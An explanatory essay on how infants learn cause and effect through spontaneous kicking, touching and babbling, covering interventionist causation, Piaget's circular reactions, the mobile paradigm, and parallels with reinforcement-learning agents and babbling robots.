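# How infants learn cause and effect through exploration and babbling, and what this suggests for learning agents

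## What it means to learn causes by acting

Causal learning means finding out which events bring about which others, whether the learner is a person, an animal or a machine. In humans it starts before speech and before crawling. For example, a three-month-old baby might lie in a crib with a ribbon running from one ankle to a toy hanging overhead. The baby kicks for no particular purpose, and the toy swings. After a few minutes the baby is kicking much more than before. Psychologists have studied scenes like this for more than fifty years, partly because the baby has no language, little skill with its hands and nobody to explain the ribbon, and so has little else to go on. Engineers who build artificial agents face a related problem, since a program that controls a robot or plays a video game also has to find out what its commands do, often by trying them.

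The extra kicking has more than one possible explanation. The baby may have grasped that kicking moves the toy. The toy's movement may have been pleasant, so that the baby kicked more often without expecting anything to happen. Or the moving toy may excite the baby, and excited babies thrash about. These explanations differ greatly in how much the baby understands, and choosing between them requires a definition of cause.

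### Watching and intervening

Two things are correlated when knowing about one helps to predict the other. A barometer's needle falls before a storm, so it helps to predict the storm, but turning the needle by hand would not cause one. Air pressure drives both the needle and the storm. On the account that many philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists now favour, X causes Y if intervening on X would change Y. Intervening means setting a variable from outside instead of watching it vary. *Causation and Manipulability*, James Woodward's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out this "interventionist" definition and its rivals.

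Under the interventionist definition, one thing can cause another even if no one intervenes or could. The moon causes the tides because the tides would change if something moved the moon. The definition also doesn't require knowledge of the mechanism, so a baby could know that kicking moves the toy without knowing how the ribbon pulls it. This makes it a fairer standard for babies than some rival theories, which count a relation as causal only if a continuous physical process, carrying energy or momentum, links the two events.

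Acting can show whether one event causes another when watching alone cannot. Suppose no ribbon ties the baby's leg to the toy, but a draught blows through the room in half of all minutes. The baby, feeling the cold, moves a leg in 80 per cent of minutes with a draught and 20 per cent of those without. The toy moves in 90 per cent of minutes with a draught and 10 per cent of those without. Someone who only watches will notice that the leg and toy tend to move together. Four in five of the minutes in which the leg moves have a draught, so the toy moves in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 per cent of them, compared with 26 per cent of the minutes in which the leg is still.

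Now let an adult toss a coin each minute, lifting the leg on heads and holding it still on tails. The coin knows nothing of the draught. The toy moves in 50 per cent of minutes either way, and the apparent connection is gone. If a ribbon does join leg to toy, so that every leg movement moves it, the coin gives a different result:

| | Toy moves when the leg moves | Toy moves when the leg is still | Difference |
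|---|---|---|---|
| No ribbon, watching | 74% | 26% | 48 points |
| No ribbon, coin decides | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Ribbon, watching | 100% | 26% | 74 points |
| Ribbon, coin decides | 100% | 50% | 50 points |

Someone who only watches would see a strong connection in both rooms, and would overestimate the leg's contribution even where the ribbon is real. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that separates observing from intervening. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y given that X was *observed* to be x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y given that an intervention *set* X to x. Here, the intervention removes the draught's influence on the leg and leaves the other causal links in the room unchanged.

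Psychologists who study infants use the word "contingency" to mean that an event depends on an action, which makes the event more likely when the action occurs than when it does not. If a draught both prompts an infant to move and causes an event, the event will also be more likely when the infant moves, even though it does not depend on the movement. A learner that only counts coincidences will therefore sometimes conclude that its actions cause events they do not affect, and how often this happens depends on what prompted its movements.

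### When a kick counts as an experiment

In 1993, the philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price built a theory of causation on roughly the idea that an action reveals causes whenever the agent performs it freely. They proposed that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. They also held that everyone knows from an early age what it is to do one thing and thereby achieve another. If they were right, a baby's experience of acting would be the source of the whole concept of causation.

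An action can be freely chosen and still fail to show what causes what, so freedom is the wrong requirement. In a counterexample from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an experimenter looks up the air pressure and freely chooses to set a barometer's needle to match. The needle's position is still correlated with storms but doesn't cause them. In another, a doctor freely gives patients a useless drug, and taking it is correlated with recovery only because being treated encourages them.

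Woodward and his fellow philosopher Christopher Hitchcock replaced freedom with four conditions on an intervention:

- It takes over X completely, so that whatever used to drive X no longer does.
- It does not reach Y by a path that bypasses X.
- Nothing that prompts it also affects Y by such a path.
- It leaves the other causes of Y as they were.

Babies can easily break these rules. If a draught makes a baby kick, it may also move the toy, so the baby is like the experimenter who peeked at the air pressure. If the baby kicks and cries out in the same burst of effort, the cry may bring a parent, who taps the toy. And if the toy's swinging sets off the kicks, the toy is at least partly causing the leg to move.

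Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, argue that in many ordinary circumstances deliberate actions still meet the requirements, and so identify real causes. The point can be extended, cautiously, to movements that are not deliberate. An aimless kick resembles the coin toss, as long as nothing that moves the toy also triggers the kick, so it may be a cleaner experiment than one made in excitement. But a clean experiment only provides evidence, and what the baby learns from that evidence is still an open question.

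There is also more to learn than whether kicking works. Let X be how hard the baby kicks, Y how far the crib's frame shakes and Z how far the toy swings, and let U and V stand for everything else that affects the frame and the toy. One possible arrangement is

Y = aX + U

Z = bX + cY + V

Here the kick moves the toy partly through the ribbon (b) and partly by shaking the frame (c). Substituting the equation for Y into the equation for Z gives

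Z = dX + W, where d = b + ac and W = cU + V

The rewritten pair, Y = aX + U and Z = dX + W, fits every observation of X, Y and Z exactly as well as the original. As a causal claim, however, it means that the frame has no influence on the toy. The two versions differ in their predictions only when somebody shakes the frame directly, in which case the toy will swing under the original but not under the rewritten version. A baby who has only ever kicked could predict the toy perfectly from either. A causal model distinguishes them because it represents what would change if something were changed, as well as what tends to occur together.

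The definition does not specify who must intervene. Meltzoff (2007), in *Infants' Causal Learning*, points out that the intervention may be one's own, another person's, or a "natural experiment" with no agent. He notes that this fits poorly with older theories of infancy, which treated learning by doing and learning by watching as separate achievements. One tradition, following the psychologist Albert Michotte, held that babies perceive causation long before they can use it. The other followed the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who thought that young infants learn little from pure observation and have to act for themselves.

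### Piaget's circular reactions

Piaget watched his own three children, Jacqueline, Lucienne and Laurent, and sometimes intervened to test an idea. His central observation was that when a baby's movement produced an interesting result by chance, the baby worked to get that result again. He called this loop a circular reaction and distinguished three kinds by where the result lies and what the baby does with it. Ginsburg and Opper (2016), in *Infancy*, retell his theory with long extracts from his notes. The ages they give for each kind are approximate, and Laurent was often early.

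Primary circular reactions, from about one to four months, centre on the baby's own body. Laurent's hand brushed his mouth and he sucked it, and when it fell away he tried to bring it back. When Laurent was one month and three days old, Piaget counted thirteen returns in a row.

*Secondary* circular reactions, from about four to ten months, involve things outside the body. Piaget's best-known example closely resembles the baby with the ribbon. When Laurent was two months and 24 days old, his bandaged hands were tied with strings to the handle of his bassinet to stop him sucking them. Piaget retied the strings to some celluloid balls with a rattle inside. Laurent shook the balls by chance, looked, and shook them more and more.

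Piaget considered that Laurent might be doing this without understanding the cause. The shaking might have delighted the boy, and delight might have made him wave his arms, which would shake the balls again. So the next day Piaget connected only the right hand. Both arms moved equally, and he reserved judgement. Two days later the right arm swung regularly while the left hardly moved. Laurent also blinked as his hand began to move, before the rattle did, as if he expected it to move. When he paused and joined his hands, only the right one started moving again. About two weeks later Piaget moved the string to the left arm, and after one accidental shake the left arm swung while the right lay almost still.

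Moving the string to the other arm was a good test, because general excitement would not explain why the baby moved the connected arm more, or why that preference switched sides with the string. But a baby who merely repeated whichever movement was last followed by something pleasant would also come to favour the connected arm. The blink suggests prediction, though it is one father's observation of one child. Piaget made only modest claims for the secondary reactions, since the baby finds the goal by accident and then tries only to reproduce it. He also noted that a baby who has learned to shake rattles by pulling a cord will keep pulling it to affect things two yards away, which suggests that the baby treats the pull itself as the cause and ignores what the cord is attached to.

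Piaget dated the first truly intentional acts to the next stage, in which babies start with a goal and use one familiar action to clear the way for another. At seven months, for example, his son Laurent struck Piaget's hand aside to reach a matchbox.

*Tertiary* circular reactions, from about twelve to eighteen months, add variation. Laurent began them at ten months. At first he was absorbed in letting go of things, but some days later he was watching them fall instead. Then he lay on his back and dropped a celluloid swan, a box and other objects, holding his arm sometimes upright and sometimes slanted. When something landed in a new place, he dropped it there two or three more times before changing his aim. This looks much more like an experiment than shaking the rattle does, because the baby varies the cause and watches how the effect changes.

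### From the nursery to the laboratory

Observations of three children, made only by their parents, could not show how general these findings were. In the 1960s psychologists began to set up contingencies deliberately and count infants' responses. In 1966 John Watson published a paper on the development of what he called "contingency awareness" in early infancy. In 1969 Carolyn Rovee-Collier, then publishing as Rovee, reported the experiment that gave the field its standard method, the mobile paradigm. In this method, moving one limb sets a mobile or another display in motion.

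Carolyn Rovee-Collier first noticed at home that a baby will kick more when kicking moves a mobile. According to the review *Making the World Behave* (2021), she was trying to study for her exams while her six-week-old son cried, and she tied the silk belt of her dress from his foot to his mobile. He kicked more when the belt was tied and stopped when it was not. In the published experiment, babies doubled or tripled their kicking within minutes. Some reviewers thought the result trivial, "something a cockroach could learn". Another called the data wonderful but refused to believe them because Piaget had said babies could not do this.

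Piaget's notes hardly support that refusal. *Making the World Behave* states that he interpreted Laurent's arm movements as joy and not as conscious coordination, but the extracts in Ginsburg and Opper show that he considered this reading for a few days and then dropped it, before Laurent was three months old. The cockroach is a reasonable objection to inferring understanding from a rise in kicking alone, since simple animals also repeat rewarded actions.

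### Agents that learn from reward

Computer scientists have worked out in detail what repeating rewarded actions involves, and what a learner would need in order to do more than that. In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns by trial which actions bring the most reward over time. The agent may be a robot or a program in a simulated world. Four terms describe its situation.

The *state* is the part of the agent's current circumstances that affects what happens next, for example that a toy hangs overhead, a ribbon is attached and the leg is at rest. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, such as kick or lie still. The *reward* is a number that scores each step, usually by a rule the designer chooses. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, often with some randomness. At every step the agent observes the state, acts, receives a new state and a reward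 from the world, and adjusts its policy. It aims for a high total reward over time, usually counting later rewards somewhat less than immediate ones.

Agents differ in what they store. A *model-free* agent keeps a record of what paid off. In the simplest version it holds one number, Q, for the worth of each action in each state, and after receiving a reward r it shifts that number part of the way towards r:

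new Q = old Q + α(r − old Q)

If the step size α is 0.2, the value of kicking starts at 0, and every kick that swings the toy earns a reward of 1, that value rises to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.49. The agent kicks more and more, but it has stored no information about the toy.

A *model-based* agent learns or is given a way to predict what its actions will do, such as that in this state a kick will probably make the toy swing and lying still will probably not. It separately estimates what a swinging toy is worth, and it chooses by working out where each action would lead. Engineers call the predictor a world model when the agent learns it from experience.

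The two agents may behave identically while the ribbon stays in place, but they can differ if someone cuts it in full view. A model-based agent that has learned what the ribbon does can stop kicking at once. A model-free agent that has never kicked without the ribbon has not learned that doing so brings no reward. If it treats the new situation like the old one, it has to learn this from failed kicks, and four of them lower the value of kicking only from 1 to about 0.41.

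Goddu and Gopnik (2024), in *The development of human causal learning and reasoning*, illustrate the contrast between model-free and model-based learning with a dog that barks to go out. A model-free dog barks at the door even when nobody is there to open it, while a model-based dog barks only when somebody is. The example is helpful but does not quite separate the two. If a dog's state includes whether a person is present, trial and error will also teach it to bark only when someone is there, because barking alone was never rewarded. To test the difference convincingly, an experimenter must change something whose consequences the learner has not yet experienced, and check whether its behaviour changes before new rewards or disappointments can retrain it.

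A third dog, which gets excited at the sound of a key in the lock, differs from the other two because it has learned to predict one event from another but not how to bring either about. Goddu and Gopnik therefore count reinforcement learning, but not association, as an early form of causal understanding. They call this understanding "first-personal" because it covers only what follows from the learner's own actions. It seems generous to call model-free learning causal understanding. A stored number for barking reflects a real causal relation, but it does not represent the door's opening, so it falls short of a causal model.

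Model-based agents come closer to learning causes by acting, and in one respect their task is easier than a baby's. If a program chooses its actions using only the recorded state and a random number, an unrecorded draught cannot prompt it to kick. When it compares steps that began in the same state, only the random number can explain why its actions differed. Nobody has such a record of what prompts a baby's kick.

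The reasons for learning may differ too. Yiu and colleagues observe that classic RL agents learn about the world only to gain more reward, whereas theories of causal learning assume a learner who wants an accurate picture of the world and uses it later. Some newer agents narrow this gap by generating their own rewards for surprise, learning or control over what happens.

We can then ask which of these learners infants resemble, and from what age. A three-month-old whose kicks move a toy might be kicking out of excitement, repeating an action that worked before, or predicting what the kick will do. Even a baby who predicts the effect may know only about its own kicks, and not that a brother's hand or a gust of wind would also move the toy.

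## Moving and making sounds without a goal

In the first months, few of a baby's actions have an obvious purpose. Babies wave their arms, kick, brush their own faces and coo. They could learn what their bodies do by moving and making sounds in this way. How much they can learn depends on how often they move, how much the movements vary and what prompts them.

### Touching and walking

Infants get much of their earliest data through touch. DiMercurio, Connell and colleagues (2018), in *A Naturalistic Observation of Spontaneous Touches to the Body and Environment*, filmed four babies nearly every week from about three weeks of age until they could hold up their heads, at nine to thirteen weeks. Each baby lay on its back for five minutes with nothing particular to look at, then usually for five more with colourful toys in view but out of reach. Coders divided the body into 20 areas and the floor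 into three, and logged every contact by either hand that lasted at least 0.28 seconds.

The babies averaged 113 contacts in the first five minutes and 105 in the second, or more than 20 a minute. Each hand touched about nine areas per session and spent roughly half its time in the air between them. The babies touched their bodies more often than the floor (13 times a minute versus 8), but touches to the floor lasted longer. In about a third of all contacts, the hand slid across two or more areas without lifting.

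A baby gets more information from touching its own body than from touching the floor. When its hand touches its cheek, the baby feels contact on both the hand and the cheek, and senses the position of its arm through its muscles and joints (proprioception). When its hand touches the floor, it feels contact only on the hand. In principle, a baby could use this difference to learn where its body ends.

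Nobody can record all these sensations from inside a baby, so *Simulating Infant First-Person Sensorimotor Experience via Motion Retargeting from Babies to Humanoids* (López, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2026) approximated them by replaying nearly two minutes of a six-month-old's movements on a humanoid robot and several simulated bodies. One simulated infant, MIMo, has 13,833 touch sensors. The baby's self-touches activated sensors mostly on the hands, torso and lower legs, and most of the others stayed inactive throughout. This tiny sample illustrates how unevenly spontaneous movement can stimulate touch sensors across the body.

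Posture also limits what a baby can try, and adults often decide the posture. For *Natural Statistics of Infants' Everyday Motor Experiences*, Franchak, Rousey and Wang (2026) put motion sensors in the leggings of 67 infants at home and analysed recordings that averaged six hours. At 4 to 7 months, more of the periods infants spent in one position lasted several minutes, and some lasted over an hour. At 11 to 14 months, a greater share lasted less than a minute, so the older infants had a more varied mix of positions to learn from.

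Infants keep moving without a destination after they become able to go where they like. The average toddler takes about 2,400 steps in an hour of free play, according to earlier research cited in *Variations in Infants' Physical and Social Environments Shape Spontaneous Locomotion* (Hoch, Hospodar and colleagues, 2024). Many of those steps lead nowhere in particular. *Changes in Posture and Interactive Behaviors as Infants Progress* describes a study in which infants most often stopped walking in the middle of the floor, and often came across toys when they were already moving. Fifteen-month-olds walk as much in a room without toys as in one full of toys that encourage walking, though the toys lead them to explore more of the room.

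How much infants move still depends on their surroundings. Hoch and colleagues watched 40 infants aged 12 to 22 months for about eight minutes in each of four conditions. The infants moved more with strollers, balls and brooms than with xylophones and shape sorters. When a caregiver joined in, they moved even less with the xylophones and shape sorters, but about as much as before with the other toys. *Changes in Posture* also reports that infants directed more of their behaviour at targets as they learned to get around. Aimless walking continues alongside this purposeful behaviour, so an inability to do anything else can't fully explain it.

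### Sounds directed at nobody

Babies also make many speech-like sounds that are not addressed to anyone. Long, Bowman and colleagues (2020), in *Social and endogenous infant vocalizations*, recorded six infants in a laboratory playroom at about 3, 6 and 10 months, in 36 sessions that averaged 19 minutes. A parent tried to engage the baby for part of the time and talked to another adult in the room for the rest. Coders judged that about 75 per cent of the 6,388 speech-like sounds, not counting cries and laughs, were directed at nobody.

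Undirected sounds outnumbered social ones by two to one even when the parents were trying to interact, though the researchers had expected mostly social sounds then. When the parents were busy, the ratio was four to one. These ratios depend on judgements about the infants' intentions, and sounds with no clear purpose counted as undirected, which raises the undirected total. But a simpler check gave a similar result, with a coder watching with the sound off finding that the infants were not looking at anyone during 72 per cent of the sounds.

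Long, Ramsay and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on the origin of language*, studied all-day home recordings of 40 infants in the second half of their first year. The infants made far more sounds in independent vocal play than in turn-taking with caregivers, although their most speech-like syllables came during turn-taking. The paper cites estimates of about 3,500 speech-like sounds a day, or four to five per waking minute. These findings do not show that babies vocalise most when alone, and *Language Origins Viewed in Spontaneous and Interactive Vocal Rates* finds the evidence for that claim unconvincing because of weaknesses in the methods. It does accept that babies vocalise a good deal without prompting.

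### Noise, anatomy or exploration

This activity could be random noise from an immature nervous system. Its patterns could also come from the build of the body and from circuits in the spinal cord, which can produce rhythmic leg movements without detailed control from the brain. Or babies could already be exploring, meaning that what they do next depends on what they have found out so far.

Pure noise is the easiest of these to rule out, at least for sounds. *Infant vocal category exploration as a foundation for speech development* (Yoo, Su and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,154 all-day recordings of 130 infants, using 21 random five-minute segments from each recording. It tested whether squeals, and separately growls, were more common relative to ordinary vowel-like sounds in some segments than in others. Squeals were significantly clustered in 40 per cent of recordings and growls in 39 per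 cent, compared with the 5 per cent or so expected at most if the sounds fell at random. Every infant had at least one recording with significant clustering.

Yoo and colleagues interpret the clusters as a sign that babies practise one kind of sound at a time. That is possible, but a baby's mood, posture and tiredness change over a day, and any of these could make squealing more likely for a while. The researchers left out segments in which the baby slept throughout or cried and whimpered five times or more. This removed much of the distress but not the excitement. Clustering appeared even in the first two months, when coders have trouble telling growls from grunts of effort.

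Some of the structure in movement comes from the body. Newborns make stepping movements if an adult holds them upright, and *Development of Locomotor-Related Movements in Early Infancy* reviews evidence that the underlying patterns of muscle activity persist and recombine as walking develops. According to *Extended Skill Learning*, the stepping itself usually disappears at around two months and returns towards the end of the first year. The psychologist Esther Thelen found that young babies stepped more when she held them in water, which supported their legs, and less when she added small weights. The same nervous system can therefore produce more or less stepping depending on how heavy the legs are. Gravity may influence touch in a similar way. In DiMercurio and colleagues' recordings, the babies' hands made and broke contact most often with the floor, where an arm tends to end up when its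 muscles relax.

Exploration is harder to demonstrate. DiMercurio and colleagues review suggestive findings from before and just after birth. Fetuses slow their hands as they near the mouth, and open the mouth before the hand arrives. In newborns only a few hours old, about three-quarters of arm movements met one research team's criteria for anticipatory movements. But the mouth may be a special case. When researchers put small buzzers on three-month-olds' bodies, the babies moved their whole bodies more instead of reaching for the buzzer. By then they had probably touched themselves many thousands of times, but that experience had not yet taught them to find a spot on their own skin.

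DiMercurio and colleagues conclude that infants actively explore their bodies from the first day. Their counts are consistent with this but don't establish it. Having toys in view made no detectable difference to the babies' touching. The babies moved their hands between areas about 27 times a minute at three weeks and 19 times at twelve weeks. This decline might reflect learning or simply growth, and the study did not measure what the babies had learned.

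Solitary sounds raise a similar difficulty. *Cross-species parallels in babbling* compares them to the way infants repeatedly handle and examine a toy, and treats both as a kind of practice. Yet research cited by Long and colleagues in their study of home recordings found that profoundly deaf infants make speech-like sounds about as often as hearing infants do in the first year. Babies therefore don't need to hear themselves to keep vocalising at the usual rate, though deaf babies may be exploring the feeling of their throats vibrating and their mouths moving. Long and colleagues suggest that evolution favoured frequent vocalising because it showed caregivers that a baby was healthy. If so, babies might enjoy making sounds and learn from them, even though the habit did not first evolve for learning.

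Whatever their origin, aimless movements can work like the coin toss that decided when to lift the baby's leg. Engineers rely on this when they deliberately make robots move at random.

### How a robot babbles

Jacquey, Baldassarre and colleagues (2019), in *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development*, describe an artificial agent that starts with random movements, happens to touch a bell hanging nearby, hears it ring and tries to make it ring again. The first stage is motor babbling. Let q be a list of joint commands and x the result, such as the position of the robot's hand. The procedure is then:

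1. Choose a set of commands q at random.
2. Send it to the motors and record the result x.
3. After many trials, fit a function f that brings f(q) as close as possible to the recorded x.

The function f is a forward model because it predicts the result x = f(q) of a command q. To reach for an object, the robot searches for a q whose predicted result is close to the object's position. Each command was chosen at random, so the data come from interventions, and f estimates where the hand would go *if* the robot issued a given command. This is causal knowledge, but only about the robot's own body.

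A robot can have too many possible commands to try them all. With ten joints and ten settings for each, it has 10^10 possible postures, which would take about 317 years to try at one per second. It doesn't have to try them all, because similar commands usually have similar results and the model can fill in the gaps. But random sampling also covers the arm's range unevenly. If an arm has ten equal links and each joint can turn full circle, random postures typically put the hand about √10, or 3.2, link lengths from the shoulder, although the arm can stretch to 10, so the robot gets very little practice at long reaches.

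Goal babbling starts from the result instead. It uses an *inverse* model, g, which takes a desired result and returns a command that should produce it: q = g(x). The robot begins with a crude version of g, perhaps one that gives the same resting posture for every request, and improves it as follows:

1. Choose a desired result x*.
2. Try the current best command plus some random noise: q = g(x*) + noise.
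3. Record the actual result x.
4. Adjust g so that, when asked for x in future, it returns something closer to the q just used.
5. Choose another desired result and repeat.

In step 4, the robot learns from its misses. If it aims 10 centimetres to the left and its hand lands only 7 centimetres away, it now has a command for reaching 7 centimetres to the left. Because of the noise, it keeps finding commands slightly different from those it knows.

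This saves a lot of time because the robot needs only one good way of reaching each place. Ten positions along each of three dimensions make 1,000 goals. If each goal takes 100 attempts, the robot needs 100,000 attempts, or about 28 hours at one per second.

Goal babbling also helps when several commands have the same result. Suppose a robot arm moves in a flat plane and has two 10-centimetre links and an elbow that bends either way. With the shoulder at 0 degrees and the elbow at 90, the hand is 10 centimetres across and 10 up. With the shoulder at 90 degrees and the elbow at −90, the hand is in the same place. An inverse model that averages these two examples will return 45 degrees for the shoulder and 0 for the elbow. That straightens the arm and puts the hand 14.1 centimetres across and 14.1 up, almost 6 centimetres from the target. A robot that keeps making small changes to one working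 solution tends to keep its elbow bent the same way, so it is less likely to average the two.

The drawback is that the robot learns little about postures it never uses. Someone also has to decide what counts as a result, and the robot needs a rule for choosing goals. Many researchers use intrinsic rewards for this.

It is unclear which method infants' behavior resembles more. Piaget's son Laurent's effort to make a rattle move again looks closer to goal babbling, but a three-week-old's hand landing on its cheek could fit either. Jacquey and colleagues acknowledge that roboticists have generally borrowed ideas from psychology to solve engineering problems and seldom tried to explain data from infants. A robot that learns by babbling shows that the method can work, but showing that babies use it requires more evidence.

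### A simulated infant

BabyBench, which Francisco López and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a simulation environment for testing whether artificial agents can develop infant-like behaviours. It places MIMo's body in a world with realistic physics. In *Baby Sophia* (2025), Zarifis, Chalkiadakis and colleagues used it to train an agent to touch its own body and watch its own hands. The second behaviour, which psychologists call hand regard, appears in human infants at around two months and peaks in the third month.

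The agent learned self-touch through reinforcement learning, with rewards for new contacts. It earned 5 points the first time it ever touched a body part and 10 the first time a particular hand reached that part. Repeated touches within an episode each earned almost half a point at first, earned nothing by the tenth and lost almost half a point by the twentieth, which discouraged the agent from touching the same part over and over. After 8 million simulation steps, it touched 32 of 34 body parts.

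The researchers built a good deal of guidance into the training, although they describe the learning as driven purely by curiosity. They grouped 17,175 raw touch signals into 68 body regions, so the agent did not have to work out its body parts for itself. They added bonuses for touching 5, 10, 15 and more parts in one episode, and for using both hands about equally. They also started every episode in the same posture for the first half of training and varied the starting posture only in the second half. Without that schedule, agents that trained for just as long reached 26 parts from a fixed posture or 24 from random ones. Human infants may have built-in help too, but they are not given a list of body parts or a score for touching each one.

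Hand regard began with 10,000 steps of random movement. Image-processing software picked out shapes that might be hands and followed them from frame to frame. If a shape's path correlated strongly enough with the signals from the agent's joints, the software classified it as a hand and recorded its colour and size. The agent could therefore identify its hands without labelled pictures, by matching the movements it saw with those it felt. The designers supplied the shape-finding software, the method of comparison and the correlation threshold.

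The agent then earned rewards for keeping its hands in view. It practised with each arm separately before using both, but ended up looking at its left hand, which was visible to each eye more than 98 per cent of the time. The right hand was visible to the left eye 0 per cent of the time and to the right eye 4.4 per cent of the time.

The agent would have earned 2 points a step for seeing both hands with both eyes, compared with 0.5 for one hand. But the random variation around its current behaviour was too small for it to discover how. In human infants, hand regard declines by the fifth month as they begin to reach for things they see, but the agent's reward for a visible hand stayed the same however long it had been looking.

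### What variety makes possible

Varied movement lets a learner separate causes that would otherwise always occur together. If a baby always kicks with both legs at once, it can't learn from kicking which leg moves a toy. It has to sometimes move one leg without the other, which can happen by accident before the baby has any idea what to test. Varied movement also produces results the baby wouldn't have known to look for, such as the ringing of a bell within reach.

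But the learner needs a way to decide which results to remember and which to pursue. In Baby Sophia, the designers made most of those decisions. And no matter how an infant varies its kicks, they can't show what shaking the crib's frame directly would do to the toy.

A baby that never stops kicking may see the toy swing repeatedly, but it can't find out whether the toy would have swung anyway. It needs moments when its legs are still, and some way to compare the toy's movement then with its movement during kicking.

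## Detecting which events depend on one's own movement

One measure of contingency is the difference between how often a toy moves when a baby kicks and how often it moves when the baby lies still:

contingency = P(event | action) − P(event | no action)

Suppose a baby kicks in 20 of a session's 40 short intervals and rests in the other 20. If a mobile moves in 18 of the kicking intervals and 2 of the resting ones, the contingency is 18/20 − 2/20 = 0.8. If it moves in 10 of each, the contingency is 10/20 − 10/20 = 0.

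The mobile moves in 20 of the 40 intervals in both cases, so the baby sees the same amount of movement. When the contingency is zero, the mobile still moves in ten of the kicking intervals.

A short session can also mislead. Suppose a mobile has a 50% chance of moving in any interval, whether or not the baby kicks. After four intervals of kicking and four of rest, the measured contingency will be 0.5 or more in about one session in seven. After 20 intervals of each, that will happen in only about one session in 900.

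The formula compares observed frequencies, so it would still give a positive result if a draught moved both the leg and the mobile. Experimenters avoid this by controlling everything that moves the mobile. Timing also affects the result, because a baby who stops to watch whenever the mobile starts will be still while it moves, even though a kick caused the movement. A fair calculation therefore counts how often the mobile moves just after a kick begins.

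Infants seem to be sensitive to both parts of the formula. *Making the World Behave* describes experiments in which John Watson placed a pillow under infants' legs, and pressing the pillow moved a mobile. How quickly the infants learned depended on how often the mobile moved in response to them and how often it moved without them.

### The mobile paradigm

*The coordination dynamics of mobile conjugate reinforcement* (Kelso and Fuchs, 2016) describes Carolyn Rovee-Collier's 1969 experiment with 18 babies aged 9 to 12 weeks. Each baby first lay for three minutes under a brightly coloured mobile with seven to ten wooden figures, and kicked about ten times a minute. The experimenters then looped a silk cord around the baby's left ankle and hooked it to the bar that held the mobile, so that every kick shook the figures and fast kicking knocked them together noisily. In the last phase, the cord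 no longer moved the mobile.

Within five minutes of the cord being connected, the babies were kicking three times as often as a control group. The control babies also had a cord on the ankle and received the same sights, sounds and tugs, but at times unrelated to their kicks.

The standard procedure later became three minutes of baseline, nine minutes with the mobile connected and three with it disconnected. In the first and last phases, the ribbon runs from the ankle to an empty stand, so the baby feels a ribbon throughout. The baseline is necessary because some babies kick much more than others. Researchers commonly say that a baby has learned if its kicking rate reaches 1.5 times its own baseline, for example by rising from 10 kicks a minute to 15. The disconnected phase tests whether the extra kicking continues once it no longer moves the mobile. This phase sometimes begins with a brief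 increase in kicking, called an extinction burst.

Rovee-Collier and her colleagues later used the method mainly to study memory. *Making the World Behave* reports that three-month-olds who trained on successive days still remembered the mobile a week later and could tell it from a new one. A second session extended the memory only if it came soon enough. Babies who had one within three days of the first remembered the mobile eight days later, but babies who waited four days did not.

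These memory tests make excitement a less likely explanation. They begin with the mobile still and disconnected, so its movement can't cause the extra kicking. But the babies' response to a new mobile suggests that they had learned about one particular object, not a general rule that kicking moves things on ribbons.

### Why the mobile must also move by itself

A baby may move more than at baseline without having detected a contingency. In the connected phase, the mobile moves and the baby controls it, so either change could explain the increase. Babies may also grow more restless as a session goes on. To account for both problems, experimenters use a non-contingent control, in which other babies see the mobile move the same amount regardless of what they do. Experimenters can replay the mobile movements that another baby produced, or trigger the mobile at random at a matching rate.

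At three months, a mobile's movement doesn't seem to increase kicking unless the baby's kicks control it. McKirdy and Rovee (1978), in *The efficacy of auditory and visual conjugate reinforcers in infant conditioning*, tested 27 three-month-olds with the sight of a mobile, its sound, or both. Kicking increased in all three conditions, but only when what the babies saw or heard depended on their kicks.

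*Dynamical systems model of development of the action differentiation in early infancy* (Fujihira and Taga, 2023) summarises an experiment that Hama Watanabe and colleagues published in 2011. Two-month-olds moved more whether they or someone else controlled a mobile, while three-month-olds moved more when they controlled it and less when someone else did. If the experiment had only tested babies who controlled the mobile, the two-month-olds would have seemed to have learned what their movements did.

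Some studies have no non-contingent group for comparison. Tcaci Popescu, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *6-Month-Old Infants' Sensitivity to Contingency in a Variant of the Mobile Paradigm*, point to one in which 71 per cent of four-month-olds passed the usual threshold of 1.5 times baseline. Without that comparison, we cannot tell how many would have passed because they grew restless.

Babies may hold still to watch a mobile they can't control, and the two groups would then differ even if the babies who can control theirs had not sped up. So it helps to also compare each group with its own baseline, as Watanabe and colleagues did.

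### Which limb, and from what age

Comparing a baby's two legs can further test whether general excitement explains the kicking. In 1978, Rovee-Collier and colleagues tied a ribbon from a mobile to one of each baby's legs and later switched it to the other. Three-month-olds came to kick more with the newly connected leg and less with the old one.

In 2006, Watanabe and Taga connected a mobile to one of each infant's arms and found that the response gradually narrowed to that arm with age. Two-month-olds moved all four limbs more, three-month-olds moved both arms more, and four-month-olds moved only the connected arm more. But other teams could not confirm that babies are so selective this early. *Development of body knowledge as measured by arm differentiation in infants* (Jacquey, Tcaci Popescu and colleagues, 2019) cites one study of three-month-olds in which the connected leg moved faster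 but not more often, and another that found no difference between the legs.

In both of the positive studies, most of the babies also dropped out or were excluded. Rovee-Collier's team had lost 70 per cent by the final phase, and Watanabe and Taga kept 48 infants and excluded 100. Babies who stay calm and alert for a whole session may also learn best.

In *A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm*, Spisak, Tcaci Popescu and colleagues (2025) reviewed the evidence and concluded that from about two months, infants move more when they control a mobile, and that from five to six months, they reliably move the connected limb more than the others. There is reason for caution about the two-month figure, because Watanabe's two-month-olds also moved more when they had no control over the mobile.

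The second age seems to mark when the effect becomes dependable in laboratories, not when it first appears. In *Effects of Gahvora Cradling on Learning, Motor Behavior, and Expression of Affect*, Karasik, Robinson and Dodojonova (2026) tested 26 three-month-olds at home in Tajikistan. These infants spent most of each day in a gahvora, a cradle that binds the limbs, torso and head. Earlier research by the same team found that infants of that age are in it for 18 to 22 hours a day. Even so, the infants in the study kicked more with the connected leg than with the free one.

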